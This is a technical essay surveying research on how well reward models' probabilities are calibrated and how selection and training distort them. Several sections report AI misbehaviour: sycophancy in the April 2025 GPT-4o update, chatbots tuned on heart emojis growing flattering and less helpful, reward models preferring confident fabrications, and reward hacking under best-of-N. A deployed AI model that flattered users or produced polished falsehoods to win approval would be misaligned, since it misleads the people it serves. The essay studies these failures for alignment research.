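Such figures limit the confidence of any calibrated reward model. If a share $p$ of labellers prefers one of two summaries, two random labellers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every pair of news summaries divided the labellers in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 66.9% would mean a split of about 79 to 21. At the other extreme, labellers might be unanimous on 34% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, which gives the same agreement rate but an average majority of 67%. Any other mixture gives an average majority between these two. A reward model that predicted every vote share exactly would therefore have an average confidence between 67% and 79%, and a calibrated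 model with less information would be less confident. A model that averaged 95% on these pairs would be overconfident, however well it ranked the summaries.

The limit depends on which event the probability describes, though. When the researchers in the study compared summaries independently, they agreed 73% of the time on one set of pairs. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Persuasion may explain some of the difference, but discussion probably also brought out errors that one reader had missed. A confidence of 95% could be right for "the summary that researchers would choose after discussion" and far too high for "the summary that a labeller will choose".

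### Which group of people?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) compared how crowdworkers, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and reward models trained on crowdworkers' choices judged about 320 pairs. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. So although the reward models were fairly well calibrated against crowdworkers' choices, their probabilities did not describe what the researchers would choose.

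The reward models agreed most with the crowdworkers, but the largest one also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is probably because a reward model predicts the typical vote, which averages out individual mistakes. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

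In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for differences between groups in MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a label. Jha then kept the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label still differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups preferred opposite responses on 9.2%.

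Chance alone could produce many of those reversals. If a single population split 80 to 20 on every pair, and two groups of two people were drawn from it, the groups would pick opposite winners in 11% of the cases where both were unanimous. Jha's figures are therefore strong evidence that individuals disagree but weaker evidence that experts and crowdworkers want different things. It is harder to explain by chance why three LLM judges all matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha considered noise in the labels as an explanation but dropped it when the most consistent judges showed the smallest effect.

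Neither group necessarily resembles the person who asked the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one response in each pair written using personal information about them. When participants strongly preferred one response, existing reward models predicted which one 58.8% of the time on average, even with the personal information in the prompt. A small model fitted to other participants' choices was right 72.8% of the time.

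### Large margins on divided pairs

A reward model should at least give smaller score differences to pairs that divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences* using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. They read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Response length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements, and unclear prompts to about 20%. Errors in a response contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so doubt about checkable facts explains only a minority of the disagreement.

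The reward models' scores hardly reflected the divisions. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a small gap identifies a divided pair. For every ordinary reward model they tried, including two large public ones, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help. LLM judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of the pairs where they were divided.

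Predicting the spread of opinion worked better. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and treated a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 were likely. This modestly raised the AUROC, to 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but lowered accuracy at predicting preferences by about two percentage points.

A reward model can be calibrated and still fail to distinguish consensus from disagreement among annotators, because calibration describes only averages. Thies and colleagues consider drawing that distinction one of the purposes of calibration. If annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly divided on the other half, a model is calibrated when it always gives a probability of 0.75 to the majority's choice, or to either response in a divided pair.

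### An ensemble that votes like the annotators

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a stricter standard that applies to each pair. They use an ensemble of $k$ reward functions with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble's vote for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)].$$

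With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for instance, the vote is 0.7 if only the second function prefers $y_2$. Let $p^*$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$E\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses from the base policy. In the example with a constant 0.75, every pair would count as an error of 0.25.

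The main theorem is that an ensemble of size proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, however many annotators there are. This follows from a simple sampling argument. If $k$ annotators are drawn at random and each is given an equally weighted reward function that matches their preferences, the expected squared error on a pair where the true share is $p^*$ is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some draw does at least as well as the average, so 25 functions can achieve $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a typical error of ten percentage points.

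The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general (assuming P ≠ NP), even for a single prompt with known vote shares. They therefore build ensembles one reward model at a time, training the first to match the vote shares and each later one to correct the remaining error, and refitting the weights after each addition.

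They tested this on four datasets, one of which used model-based scores in place of human annotators. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error on new prompts than any single reward function could achieve by voting outright for one response. On a pair that divides annotators 70 to 30, such a vote has an error of at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Beating this minimum is a fairly low bar, because an ordinary reward model can also avoid it by taking the sigmoid of the score difference and predicting 70%.

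The ensemble's advantage is that each member ranks responses consistently and can train its own policy. A chatbot could then offer several answers or choose the policy that suits the user. But Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator has fixed preferences, and they accept that vote shares alone are not enough to identify the real groups. If annotators' preferences instead wavered, the ensemble could match their votes perfectly even though its members represented groups that don't exist.

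### Approved but wrong

Even a perfect prediction of people's approval would not show that a response deserves it. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of answers written by people. In one pair, about how US presidential elections work, the first answer was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to try Google. The second was a fluent explanation, supposedly based on a web search, with false numbers such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models gave the false answer a much higher score. The largest model ranked 86% of the test pairs correctly, but its three most confident mistakes were all of this kind.

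The reward models had seen only machine-written responses in training, so they may have misjudged what crowdworkers would prefer. Or crowdworkers might really have chosen the polished answer. Their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. If crowdworkers would have chosen the polished answer, the high probability could be a correct prediction of their approval, and more labels from the same people would only confirm it.

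If readers often approve polished false answers, the approval probability may contain little information about correctness. Suppose readers approve 90% of correct answers and 80% of polished false ones. A polished answer with an even chance of being false has an approval probability of 0.85, and one that is certainly false has 0.80.

### Hearts and thumbs

Users' reactions come from the people a chatbot serves, but they reflect an even narrower kind of approval. Han and colleagues trained a model, P[Love], to predict heart emojis. It was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. It gave high scores to warm, empathetic language and to farewells, since people often end a conversation with a heart.

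Han and colleagues then trained two chatbots partly on P[Love] and compared them with a baseline in live tests, with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on P[Love] and by 28% with a larger one, so the score tracked the reaction it was meant to predict. The larger increase was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% and 2.8%.

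Hearts were somewhat correlated with lasting satisfaction. New users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may exist because people who already like a chatbot give more hearts and stay longer.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal for an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also cites too much focus on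 short-term feedback. A user may like a reply when it arrives and regret following it a month later, but the thumbs-up records only the initial reaction.

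## How well calibrated are reward models on familiar data?

Researchers can check a probability against new judgements from whichever group of people it describes. This is easiest on familiar data, meaning held-out cases from the same source as the training data, or a public benchmark with similar prompts and responses. Most published measurements use familiar data, but they differ in what the reward model has to predict.

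### Which of two responses wins?

In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran an early test of reward models trained on crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot responses. The crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in about 96,000 comparisons and, in a separate set of 44,000, the more harmful one. To measure calibration, the researchers trained on 65% of this data and tested on the remaining 35%, about 49,000 comparisons. They checked how often crowdworkers had preferred the higher-scoring response at different score gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this should happen 73% of the time for a one-point gap and 88% for a two-point gap.

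Bai and colleagues describe the models trained only on helpfulness as "very well calibrated". The models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, so their choices were right a little more often than the score differences implied. The researchers concluded that they could translate scores into win rates. If one policy's responses score a point higher than another's, people should prefer them about 73% of the time, as long as the scores stay within the tested range.

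The choice of data probably helped calibration. Crowdworkers could state how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest preference. Keeping these near-ties would presumably have lowered the accuracy at any given score difference. The test labels also came from the same pool of people as the training labels, and at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data.

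Accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and their scores lie closer together. A model can be less accurate on these pairs and still be calibrated. If two excellent responses score 3.2 and 3.0, the model predicts a 55% chance that people will prefer the first, and it is calibrated if they do so in 55% of such pairs. The shortage of training examples is more worrying, because it may lead the model to get the size of the difference wrong. The calibration curves pool all the pairs, so they don't show whether this happened.

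More recent reward models often estimate their own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four such designs. Two train several small add-ons to a language model and measure how much the add-ons' scores differ. The third scores each response repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and the fourth uses Bayesian statistics to calculate the uncertainty in a final linear layer. The models were trained on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated feedback, and tested on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of response pairs. All four designs had similar calibration, with an ECE below 0.1. None was consistently best on a combined measure of accuracy and confidence, which depended more on the language model's size and whether it had already been trained to score responses than on the design.

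An ECE below 0.1 is a lenient standard. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model with a higher error on pairs is clearly uncalibrated. *RewardUQ* also searched for settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on about 1,000 UltraFeedback comparisons before its final test.

Benchmarks usually list the preferred response first, which can also distort calibration measurements on pairs. Suppose a model gives one response in each of ten pairs a 70% chance of being preferred, and people prefer that response in seven of them. The model is perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher records only its predictions for the preferred responses, there are seven predictions of 0.7 and three of 0.3, all with a success rate of 100%, and the ECE is 0.42. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting every pair in both orders. The 0.7 group then contains seven wins and three losses, the 0.3 group contains three wins and seven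 losses, and the ECE is zero.

With this correction, a model that always predicts 0.5 also gets an ECE of zero. Most predictions from the smaller models in *RewardUQ* were near 0.5. When these models were more certain, they tended to be slightly overconfident.

The designs also produce upper and lower bounds for each probability. If two responses score 2 and 1, each give or take 0.5, the model predicts a 73% chance that the first is preferred, with bounds of 50% and 88%. The bounds had an average error below 0.01, but this measure counts an error only when the observed frequency is above an upper bound or below a lower one, so bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would have an error of zero.

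*WildReward*, the model trained on users' reactions in ordinary conversations, did better than this standard. Its ECE was 2.76% on pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can recognise subtle errors and ignore superficial style. ArmoRM, another open reward model, had an ECE of 8.81%.

The low figure comes after recalibration. The developers converted each score difference $d$ into a confidence $\sigma(ad+b)$, chose $a$ and $b$ to fit the outcomes on half of the data, and measured the error on the other half. Some correction was unavoidable because the scores are expected grades between 1 and 4. No difference can exceed 3, so without the correction no confidence could exceed about 95%. The result shows that score differences can be converted into good probabilities, but developers still need labels to do so.

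The model's predictions were more reliable when the two scores were further apart. About half of the pairs had scores more than 0.2 apart, and its predictions were correct for 87% of them. Its overall accuracy was 77% or 78%, depending on the version, which implies 67% to 70% for the other half.

### Which of four responses is best?

Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with four responses and the model has to find the correct one. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. With scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, for example, the first response has a chance of

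$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1+e^1+e^0} \approx 0.76.$$

They did not fit any correction to the benchmark's labels, so they tested the score differences as they stood.

Models with a low ECE tended to have high accuracy, but the rankings by ECE and by accuracy did not match perfectly. The link was strongest for safety and for recognising responses that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact, checkable requirements. Thies and colleagues suggest that this is because a response can be more or less on topic, so confidence can follow its quality, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong.

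Part of the link between accuracy and calibration may be arithmetic. Suppose two models both average 95% confidence in their choices. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their confidence is too high by 5 and 25 percentage points. The more accurate model is better calibrated here even if its confidence is no better at separating its right choices from its wrong ones.

The ECE in this test also pools the predictions for all four responses, which makes overconfidence look smaller. For example, if a model gives its top response a 97% chance of being correct and the other three 1% each, but the top response is correct 85% of the time, the gap for that response is 12 points. Each of the other three is correct 5% of the time, a gap of 4 points, so the pooled ECE is only 6%.

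High confidence can be justified on a benchmark where one response is correct by design. People disagree much more often about ordinary responses, so a model that is well calibrated on RewardBench 2 could still be overconfident about which response a person would choose.

### Is a single response good?

The arbitrary offset in a prompt's scores cancels in all these tests, but not when a reward model is used to judge one response by itself.

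*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 instead of one number, using the probabilities a language model assigns to those digits. The basic version was trained on about 130,000 comparisons, with a loss that raises the probability that the preferred response has the higher rating. The best-calibrated version was also trained on individual responses labeled as bad (ratings 1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9).

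The developers tested whether the predicted chances of these three levels matched RewardBench labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The ECE was 26.7% for the language model before this training, 10.6% for the basic version and 5.2% for the version with quality labels. The quality labels give the ratings a fixed meaning that comparisons cannot provide, which probably explains much of the drop from 10.6% to 5.2%. However, accuracy on the usual RewardBench test of picking the better of two responses fell from 91.3% to 88.9%.

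The quality labels in the training data came mostly from an AI model, with simple manual corrections. The low ECE therefore shows that the ratings match one labelling standard, which may differ from what users would accept.

The developers also scored 100 responses that experts had picked as high-quality and 100 picked as poor. Training on quality labels moved the scores of the good responses towards 7 to 9 and those of the poor ones towards 1 to 3. Such clear cases reveal little about calibration, because a model that gave only extreme scores would do well on them. Predictions around 60%, which should be wrong 40% of the time, are the difficult ones.

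*WildReward* tests something closer to approval, using 948 single responses from real conversations, each labelled by whether the user's feedback was positive or negative. Its model separated the two groups better than conventional reward models. But the paper reports only the AUROC, which measures ranking, so it is unclear whether responses with a predicted 80% chance of positive feedback would get it 80% of the time.

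Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how far a raw score can be from a probability. They applied the sigmoid to the scores of a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs. They tested it on PPE, using 5,120 single answers to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Only 47% of the answers with a predicted probability of 0.90 were correct, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455. This mismatch is unsurprising because training on comparisons leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary.

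They then recalibrated Skywork and two LLM judges on the same 100 labelled examples. Both judges build on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. The ordinary judge uses the probabilities of the answer letters in a multiple-choice question, while the "decision model" has an extra output layer trained to make decisions. The table shows Brier scores on held-out questions, averaged over 20 random splits. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

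| Benchmark | What the scorer predicts | Skywork | Ordinary judge | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | Whether one answer is correct | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
| JudgeBench | Which response is better | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |
| RM-Bench | Which response is better | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | Which of four is best | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |

On single answers, recalibration cut Skywork's ECE from 0.455 to 0.073. Yet its Brier score of 0.217 is only modestly better than the 0.249 from predicting 0.47 every time. Recalibrating with the labels corrected the general level of the predictions, but it couldn't make the model better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It also shifts the scores for every prompt by the same amount, so it cannot remove offsets that differ between prompts.

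The same model had by far the best Brier scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, beating the decision model in all 20 splits. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the decision model, so they had no incentive to exaggerate this result. But Skywork did worse than the decision model on JudgeBench, so comparing responses doesn't guarantee good probabilities.

Even without labels, the judges' probabilities were much better calibrated on single answers. Across the five subjects, the ECE was 0.08 to 0.16 for the decision model and 0.09 to 0.21 for the ordinary judge. The judges are asked whether the answer is correct, so a probability of 0.5 has a definite meaning from the start.

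Most of the favourable evidence therefore comes from comparing responses to the same prompt, and some of the best figures come after recalibration on the benchmark itself. The few tests of single responses use correctness or quality levels as the outcome. None of these studies compares the predicted probabilities with judgements from a stated group of people about whether each response is acceptable. An ECE of 3% on pairs is therefore little help to a developer who wants to send only responses with a 90% chance of approval.

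### What an average error hides

An average over subjects can conceal large differences between them. Before recalibration, answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model gave a probability above 0.9 should have been correct more than 90% of the time. They were correct 94% of the time for general knowledge, 91% for instruction following and 87% for mathematics, but only 76% for graduate-level science and 74% for code. The pooled figure is 83%, which is at least four percentage points from the figure for any one subject. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't notice every case in which the code would fail.

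Some of these figures are based on few cases. Only 49 science answers had a probability above 0.9, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 85%.

Bins with few responses also add little to the ECE, however wrong they are. Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 responses and gives 100 of them a probability of 0.95, but people approve of only 55. The gap is 0.40, but the bin contains 1% of the responses, so it adds just 0.004 to the ECE. If the other bins were perfectly calibrated, that would be the model's total ECE, which is excellent. Yet if a system sent only responses scored above 0.9, people would disapprove of 45% of them.

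The ECE is similarly insensitive to rare events. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot messages that Han and colleagues studied received a heart. A model that predicted 0.2% for every message would be wrong by a factor of two, but its ECE would be 0.001. Thies and colleagues had the same problem when predicting complete rankings of many items, because each possible ranking is very unlikely. They suggest that measures of relative error might work better.

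The number of bins also affects the measured ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 1,000 responses that each have about a 50% chance of approval. With ten equally full bins, random variation alone produces an average ECE of about 4%. With a hundred bins, the average is about 12%, because each bin contains only ten responses. Using fewer bins reduces this noise but lets more real errors cancel inside each bin. Small differences between ECEs from separate studies therefore mean little unless the studies used similar bins and similar amounts of data.

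Errors on individual prompts are the hardest to find, because they can cancel out when researchers pool prompts whose responses have one label each. Checking the probability for a single response requires many people to judge it.

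## Why can choosing high-scoring responses destroy calibration?

Developers who trust a reward model's probabilities will use them to choose responses, so the chosen responses are not a random sample. If the probabilities are calibrated for every prompt at every score, they stay calibrated under best-of-N for any N and under ideal KL-regularised training.

### Selecting by score alone is harmless

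Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt score 0.9, and people approve of 90% of those. The rest score 0.5, and people approve of 50% of them. Ten draws include at least one response with a score of 0.9 about 65% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$. Best-of-10 therefore raises the average score from 0.54 to 0.76. The approval rate rises by the same amount, because a selected response with a score of 0.9 is a random pick from the responses with that score.

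The general proof is similar. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the base policy and $s(x,y)$ the score. Selection depends on a response only through its prompt and its score if it multiplies the response's probability by some weight $w(x,s)$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, w(x, s(x,y)).$$

All responses to prompt $x$ with the same score $s$ have the same weight, so it cancels when one asks how common each of them is within that group:

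$$\pi(y \mid x, s) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, w(x,s)}{\sum_{y' :\, s(x,y') = s} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, w(x,s)} = \pi_0(y \mid x, s).$$

For a given prompt, selecting responses by score changes how often each score occurs, but not the mix of responses that receive that score. The probability of approval given the prompt and the score therefore stays the same, so if it equalled the score $s$ before selection, it still does afterwards.

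Best-of-N has this form if ties are broken at random. Let $F(s)$ be the chance that a response scores at most $s$, and $F(s^-)$ the chance that it scores less than $s$. The weight is then

$$w(x,s) = \frac{F(s)^N - F(s^-)^N}{F(s) - F(s^-)},$$

where the numerator is the chance that the winning score is $s$. The ideal KL-regularised policy also qualifies, because its weight depends only on the prompt and the score. This remains true with the log-sigmoid utility that Wang and colleagues use, since the reference score is fixed for each prompt.

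### The optimizer's curse

This result may seem to contradict a well-known problem in decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, argue that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

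The estimates in this example are unbiased but not calibrated. They are unbiased because the estimates of an option worth zero average zero. Calibration requires that options with an estimate of 0.85 be worth 0.85 on average, but here they are worth zero.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to combine the estimates with a prior distribution over the true values and choose the option with the highest posterior mean, its expected value given all the estimates. If the posterior means are correct, the true value of the chosen option does not fall short of its posterior mean on average. This is because the choice depends only on the estimates, so once these are known, the expected value of the chosen option is its posterior mean. A score that is calibrated for every prompt is a posterior mean of this kind, for an outcome of 0 or 1.

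Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the curse when one evaluator scores N items. Let $V$ be the variance of the scoring error and $\lambda$ the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of

$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.51 for N = 100. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, then $\lambda = 0.5$. The best of 100 scores 3.55 above the average but is only 1.77 better than average. Halving every score's distance from the average gives the posterior means, which leave the winner unchanged and correctly predict 1.77. A developer who believed that the reliability was 0.8 would predict 2.84 and still be disappointed.

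Accepting or rejecting a single candidate can have the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for a proposed change that makes a system worse by $e$, when the measurement's random error has a standard deviation of $e$. The measurement is right on average, but if developers accept the change only when it seems to help, accepted changes look better than they are by about $1.53e$.

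The guarantee for reward models therefore holds only if scores are calibrated at every score level and for each prompt, and if selection depends on nothing about the response except its score. Each of these conditions can fail even when the usual calibration test gives an excellent result.

### Errors in rare high scores

Suppose that 1% of the responses to every prompt score 0.95, but people approve of only 65% of them. All the other responses score 0.5, and people approve of half of them. The error of 0.30 affects one response in a hundred, so it adds only 0.003 to the ECE. But best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response in its sample, so it picks one of the overrated responses whenever the sample contains one.

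| N | Chance that the winner scores 0.95 | Average score of winners | Approval rate of winners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

This is consistent with the proof, because people approve of 65% of the responses scored 0.95 both before and after selection. That score was already too high before selection, but few responses had it then.

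The overrated responses in this example are spread evenly over the prompts, which makes it a worst case in that respect. If they all belonged to 1% of the prompts, best-of-100 sampling would still draw them on only 1% of prompts, and the gap would stay at 0.003.

Best-of-N cannot pick a response more than N times as often as the base policy generates it, so selection can increase the average calibration error at most N-fold. This limit is weak in practice. To guarantee an average error below 0.05 under best-of-100, the error on responses sampled without selection would have to be below 0.0005, measured separately for each prompt. The best reward models discussed above have an ECE of about 0.03 on pairs of responses, pooled across prompts.

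KL-regularised training can concentrate on errors even more strongly. If the reward is a score between 0 and 1, the ideal policy can make a response up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as common as under the base policy, which is about 22,000 times for $\beta = 0.1$. In the example, the overrated 1% would make up 48% of the policy's responses at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.05$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about prediction error in general. A small error under the base policy does not ensure that the optimised policy is good, because the exponential weights can amplify errors where the reward is high. In the paper's simplified model, the gain from lowering $\beta$ has to be balanced against these amplified errors.

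*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an extreme example from research on business decisions, a hypothetical treatment whose benefit rises steadily with the dose, peaks just before the maximum dose and then drops to zero. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose, a straight line through the origin fits the data very well, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. But choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit means choosing the maximum, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the real benefit is zero.

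The error is systematic, so more data would not help, and a second model of the same type fitted to fresh data would make the same error. Reward models trained on similar comparisons presumably share some errors too, in which case a high score from one model for the response another scored highest is weak evidence that people would approve of it.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could lead to more employment than a random one. The standard method uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, and it produced estimated gains of around 60%. Their survey of the journal *Management Science* found 53 studies that evaluated decisions in a similar way, seven of which cited calibration as a reason to trust the results.

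### One score, different meanings

The proof holds the prompt fixed, whereas most calibration tests combine results from many prompts. Suppose people always approve of responses scored 0.9 on easy prompts, but only 80% of the time on hard ones.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all prompts | 10% | 90% |
| Share of their responses that score 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| Approval rate at a score of 0.9 | 100% | 80% |
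| Chance that best-of-10 finds a 0.9 | almost 100% | 65% |

Without selection, easy and hard prompts each supply half of the responses that score 0.9, so people approve of 90% of those responses and the score looks perfectly calibrated. With best-of-10 selection, a hundred prompts produce about 69 selected responses with that score, 10 from easy prompts and 59 from hard ones. People approve of only 83% of these, although the approval rate for each kind of prompt hasn't changed.

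Before selection, a prompt influences the pooled figure in proportion to how many of its responses score 0.9. With a large N, every prompt with any such responses contributes one selected response, so prompts where high scores are rare gain influence. The reward model seems more likely to overrate the responses to those prompts than to underrate them, because when good responses are scarce, a larger share of the high scores will be mistakes, unless the model allows for the difficulty of the prompt. If it did underrate them, selection would make the pooled scores too low.

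Real scores vary in meaning like this. For example, answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model rated above 0.9 were correct much less often in code than in general knowledge. If high scores are rarer for code, code will make up a larger share of the high-scoring winners as a developer draws more responses.

### Training can tell equal scores apart

Suppose now that a score of 0.9 is right for every prompt, but two kinds of response get it. Nine out of ten are careful answers, which people approve of 96% of the time, and the rest are confident fabrications, which people approve of 36% of the time, so the average is 90%. Best-of-N and the ideal KL-regularised policy both preserve this nine-to-one mix, as the proof requires. If training made half of these responses fabrications, people would approve of only 66% of them, but the reward model would still score them all at 0.9.

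Reweighting a fixed list of responses by score can't cause this, but real training can, because it adjusts a neural network, and what the network learns from one response affects many others. A confident style that scores well on nearly every prompt may be easier to learn than the knowledge needed to answer each one carefully. The policy can also start to write responses that the base policy almost never wrote, and earlier calibration data has little relevance to them. Experiments with trained policies are needed to find out how often this happens.

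Developers could check for the first kind of drift without human labels. Under the ideal policy, $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is the same for equally scored responses to the same prompt. If it is much higher for confident answers than for careful ones with the same score, training has done something other than reweight by score. This check wouldn't show whether people like the result.

The relationship between scores and outcomes can also change while the prompts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found this with an LLM judge. They used responses from one base policy to fit a function from the judge's scores to outcomes, then applied it to other policies' responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena. The outcomes were GPT-5's verdicts, not human judgements. The function's average prediction was accurate for a near-copy of the base policy, a stronger model and a policy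 with a different prompt, but 0.31 too high for a deliberately unhelpful policy. That policy was built to be adversarial and had not been trained on the judge's scores, so the result shows that a large shift is possible, but not that training usually causes one.

A calibrated score would be safe under any policy if, once the prompt and the score are known, nothing else about the response affected the chance of approval. Landesberg and Narayan discuss a version of this condition, which they call "mean sufficiency". It is far stronger than calibration because the score has to be right for every response. In the example, the careful answers would need a score of 0.96 and the fabrications 0.36.

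### A contest between the highest scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-N on problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. It assumes that the responses to a problem are independent draws from the same distribution. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct response scores higher than every incorrect one.

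Typical scores matter most when N is small. Going from one response to two improves accuracy if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. When N is very large, only the upper tails of the two distributions matter. If both are normal, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, even if its average is lower. Writing $\mu_c, \sigma_c$ for the mean and standard deviation of correct responses' scores and $\mu_w, \sigma_w$ for those of incorrect ones, Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest incorrect score catches up at about

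$$N^* = e^{d^2/2}, \quad \text{where } d = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c},$$

provided that $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$.

They tested the theory on a public dataset with 10,000 responses per problem. It covers 2,878 pairs, each consisting of a problem in mathematics, formal proofs or programming and a language model that tried to solve it. Six reward models scored the responses. The reported means and variances imply these shares for the four possible patterns.

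| Higher average score | Larger variance | Predicted accuracy as N grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises | 18% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises | 1% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls | 10% |

If scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually collapse in about four-fifths of cases. The measured accuracies were much better than that. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the six reward models, overall accuracy rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. It fell only in the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, from 16% to 5%. Some decline in those cases is guaranteed, because the researchers define reward hacking as an early improvement followed by a decline.

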